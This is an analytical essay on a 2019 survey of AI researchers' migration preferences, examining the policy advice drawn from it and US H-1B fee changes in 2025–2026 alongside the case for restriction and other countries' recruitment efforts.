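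US net flow began to fall in late 2022, according to Zeki's 2025 report, as covered in Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* (2025). The report attributes the fall to cuts to federal science funding, less hiring by large companies, and other countries' efforts to build their own AI industries. The visa changes of 2025 and 2026 came too late to have started the fall, but they may have made it steeper.

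## What have policymakers and governance researchers drawn from it?

The researchers who ran the survey were the first to draw policy conclusions from it. Three of the seven worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The Centre published their policy report jointly with Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Zwetsloot and colleagues advise the US, which is already attractive, to make entry easier. They advise the UK and Canada to lower their barriers and also make themselves more appealing. They advise China to work on its appeal rather than its visas, because its main problem is that few foreigners want to go there.

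The policy report's summary and conclusion differ on the UK and Canada. According to the summary, legal barriers are the biggest obstacle for both countries, though less so than for the US. In the conclusion, the picture is "more mixed". The conclusion fits the survey answers better, since far fewer non-residents ticked the UK or Canada than the US.

### How well the answers support the advice

The advice to the US combines its popularity with the 69% of US residents who called visas a serious problem for research. Neither figure is an estimate of how many more researchers would come if the rules changed. That number is roughly

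extra arrivals = people who might come × change in their average chance of coming

and the survey measures only the first term. Suppose the 134 non-residents who ticked the US had a 40% chance of moving there on average. If easier visas raised that to 45%, about seven more people would arrive. If they raised it to 60%, 27 more would. The answers are equally compatible with both.

Zwetsloot and colleagues also didn't ask which visa problems were the worst, which they list as a question for future research. The answer matters a lot for choosing a remedy. A higher H-1B cap would help Google hire from abroad but wouldn't directly help Stanford, which is exempt from the cap. Simpler paperwork would help both, but while companies want more visas than the cap allows, it would mostly change which of their candidates get in rather than how many.

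According to the policy report, the 69% figure "bolsters" complaints by leading American machine learning scientists, who had called visa restrictions "one of the largest bottlenecks to our collective research productivity". The figure does show that the complaint was common beyond a few prominent people, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the respondents came from the same community as the scientists who complained.

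Zwetsloot and colleagues observe in "Skilled and Mobile" that many researchers reported visa problems in the UK and Canada, even though both governments had taken steps to help skilled migrants. The UK announced its points-based system in 2020, after the survey had closed, so the British answers can't be used to judge that system.

The advice to China is only partly convincing. China's low appeal is clear enough, since only about 5% of people without a Chinese first degree selected it. The claim that visas are not the obstacle is much weaker, because it rests on the 16% of residents who saw a visa problem, which is about three people out of 21. At most ten of the 21 were proxy non-citizens, so probably at least half had never needed a Chinese visa. "Skilled and Mobile" is more cautious than the policy report, saying only that China "may" be facing a problem of appeal rather than a legal one.

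China has since overtaken the US in its share of NeurIPS authors, mostly because of people who earned their first degree there. A country that produces so many researchers can apparently do well without being popular among foreigners. The advice is about recruiting abroad, which may not be the most important question for China.

### An experiment on anti-immigrant politics

Two thirds of respondents said a destination's political climate was important, but that doesn't show how many would change their plans because of it. In *Nativist policy*, Duch and colleagues (2020) used a conjoint experiment, a type of experiment Zwetsloot and colleagues later recommended, to measure how anti-immigrant policy statements affected where university students in Chile, China, India and the UK chose to move. This design separates the effect of the statements from that of everything else people know about America,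 which a checklist can't do.

The statements made Chilean and British students significantly less likely to choose the destination, but had little effect on Chinese and Indian students. Duch and colleagues note that China and India are the two most important sources of talent for American technology firms. In the 2019 survey, 127 respondents had a first degree from China or India, compared with 23 from Britain. If AI researchers react as these students did, hostile rhetoric would do little to deter the foreign researchers the US relies on most.

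The 2019 survey shows a hint of the same pattern, with researchers living in Asia less likely to tick political climate. The reason is unclear. Chinese and Indian students may expect to gain more from moving, or may already have assumed that some American politicians were hostile.

This does not show that restrictive policy is harmless. A statement can only put people off, but a refused visa or an unaffordable fee keeps out even those who still want to come. The subjects were also students making hypothetical choices, whereas most AI researchers weigh a particular job offer.

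### Why AI governance researchers care

In "Skilled and Mobile", Zwetsloot and colleagues argue that researchers' choices of where to live affect much more than the labour market. They expect these choices to influence where innovation happens, which companies succeed, countries' economic and security prospects, researchers' bargaining power, and employers' incentives to take ethics seriously. Competition for talent could also affect how governments approach the safe use of AI.

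The survey tests none of these links directly, though it comes closest on bargaining power. A researcher who can easily find work elsewhere is better placed to refuse a military project or to object when a company cuts corners on safety, and most US residents in the survey were open to moving abroad. But their openness to moving doesn't show that they had job offers, and the survey had no question about whether respondents had ever used the threat of leaving to change what an employer did.

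Immigration rules could also affect whether researchers quit in protest. Someone on an H-1B visa needs a new sponsor before moving to another American employer, so quitting is riskier for them than for a citizen. This is probably the most plausible of the links, and it would be fairly easy to study. The same respondents answered questions about trust, safety and military uses of AI, so a first step would be to compare the views of those who could leave easily with those of respondents who couldn't.

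A country with many researchers who worry about safety might regulate AI more carefully. But a government afraid of losing them to a rival might regulate less, particularly if their employers also threatened to move. We can't tell from researchers' preference for the US which is more likely.

### American policy since 2025

The US has since moved against the team's recommendations. Employers typically paid $2,000 to $5,000 for an H-1B visa before President Trump's $100,000 fee, according to *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling* (Raymond, 2026).

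CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026) reports that Judge Leo Sorokin ruled against the fee on 8 June 2026 in a case brought by 20 states. He found that it was a tax Congress had never authorised. The government appealed three days later, and on 24 July the appeals court refused to suspend the ruling during the appeal. The appeal was still pending in late August, according to the Department of Homeland Security, although Brown University's *DHS Proposed Rule* (2026) describes the July decision as upholding the ruling.

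Trump's proclamation imposing the fee was due to expire on 21 September 2026. Three days earlier, he extended it to 21 September 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump extends push for US$100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (2026). The extension didn't undo the court's ruling. The Department of Homeland Security had said in August that it would collect the fee under any extension if the courts lifted the order, so the extension mainly matters if the government wins in court.

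The fee applies to people hired directly from abroad but never applied to foreigners already in the US on student visas, who make up a large share of new H-1B recipients. It would affect a researcher in Zurich who chose the US in the survey, but not a Chinese student finishing a PhD at Berkeley. Raymond reports that few employers ever paid the fee.

The first fee mostly discourages arrivals, but the department's own proposed charge of $103,265 would also make it harder to keep people the US has already trained, because it makes no exception for graduates of American universities. That Berkeley student could join a university without the charge, but it would apply if they joined a company that needed a place under the cap to hire them.

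The department arrived at the amount by dividing the immigration costs it wants to recover by the number of visas under the cap:

$8,777,488,035 / 85,000 ≈ $103,265

The costs include immigration courts, visa processing abroad and labour enforcement, as well as the handling of H-1B petitions. The department considered spreading these costs over all applicants but decided that other applicants might be less able to pay. If the $100,000 fee came back into force, an employer subject to both fees would owe $203,265.

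The calculation assumes that employers would still use all 85,000 places. But the Institute for Progress, a think tank, expects demand to fall sharply and possibly leave the cap unfilled, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS issues proposed rule imposing $103k fee on cap-subject H-1B petitions* (2026). About a third of candidates won a place in the lottery for fiscal year 2026, so at that level of demand, roughly two thirds would have to drop out before places went unused. A twentyfold increase in cost might cause a fall that large.

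### The case for restriction

In the White House proclamation *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2025), Trump argued that employers had exploited the H-1B programme "to replace, rather than supplement, American workers". He said some had used it to hold down wages, and that replacing Americans on a large scale had harmed the economy and national security. NAFSA, an association of international educators, summarises further complaints about outsourcing firms and harm to new American graduates. The proclamation also directed agencies to favour highly skilled and highly paid foreign workers.

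Nothing in the 2019 survey refutes this. Respondents were judging what was good for AI research, not for American programmers' wages. The list of possible problems included a shortage of top researchers but not competition for jobs, so anyone who thought there were too many foreign applicants would have had to type that in. Most respondents in the US were also foreign-educated or worked with people who were, and had their own reasons to want easier visas.

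Some evidence suggests that the fee discouraged the employers it was aimed at. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee For Another Year* (2026) reports that registrations by large outsourcing firms fell by 92%. If these firms leave the lottery, AI companies have a better chance of winning places. A fee could then help a well-funded AI lab, which would gladly pay $100,000 for a researcher it might otherwise lose in the lottery.

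The $100,000 charge looks much worse for a university. Spread over a three-year visa, it comes to about $33,000 a year, which is trivial for a company paying a star researcher a million dollars but a large part of the cost of a postdoc. Most of the survey's respondents were academics. A charge that varied with salary, or an exemption for research posts, would address the complaint about cheap labour with less harm to them. The department's proposal exempts universities, but its stated purpose is to raise revenue, not to protect workers.

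Supporters of immigration also argue that skilled immigrants create opportunities for other people. Zwetsloot and colleagues cite research by Hunt and Gauthier-Loiselle, which found that in US states between 1940 and 2000, patents per person rose by 9% to 18% when immigrant graduates' share of the population rose by one percentage point. They also cite a finding that 66% of America's 50 "most promising" AI startups had at least one immigrant founder. Both findings are good reasons to expect the economy as a whole to benefit. But more patents don't necessarily mean higher wages, and an American graduate who lost a job to a cheaper worker could still be worse off.

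The proclamation's security argument is that the US becomes weaker when foreigners displace its workers. A separate worry is that researchers learn valuable techniques in America and take them to a rival state. Zwetsloot and colleagues acknowledge that China recruits abroad partly for military ends.

But most of the Chinese researchers who were in the US in 2019 were still at American institutions six years later. Refusing them visas would have sent their skills to China sooner. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a US government advisory body, similarly called immigration reform critical to "ensuring U.S. national security". The strength of the argument probably depends on the job. Vetting people who will handle sensitive work makes more sense than charging every employer the same fee, which doesn't help identify spies.

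In September 2026 Trump also signed an order calling for more scrutiny of companies accused of laying off Americans while hiring H-1B workers, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026). This targets the alleged abuse more directly than a flat fee does, since an AI lab that hasn't replaced American workers should be largely unaffected.

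### Recruitment by other countries

Other governments saw an opportunity in American restrictions. In 2025 the European Commission announced €500 million to attract researchers, and the UK set up a £54 million fund for the same purpose. Canada budgeted money that year to recruit more than 1,000 researchers from abroad and promised a faster immigration route for H-1B holders. If the survey is a guide, the European and British money is well aimed, because nearly all respondents cared about professional opportunities. Canada's offer to H-1B holders should appeal most to the proxy non-citizens in the US who cited immigration difficulties as a reason to consider moving.

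In October 2025, China introduced its K visa, which lets young science and technology graduates apply without an invitation from a Chinese employer. Zwetsloot and colleagues' advice implies that the visa will attract few foreign AI researchers, because it removes a legal barrier but not China's professional, cultural and political drawbacks. If many come anyway, visas were a bigger obstacle than the 2019 survey answers suggested.
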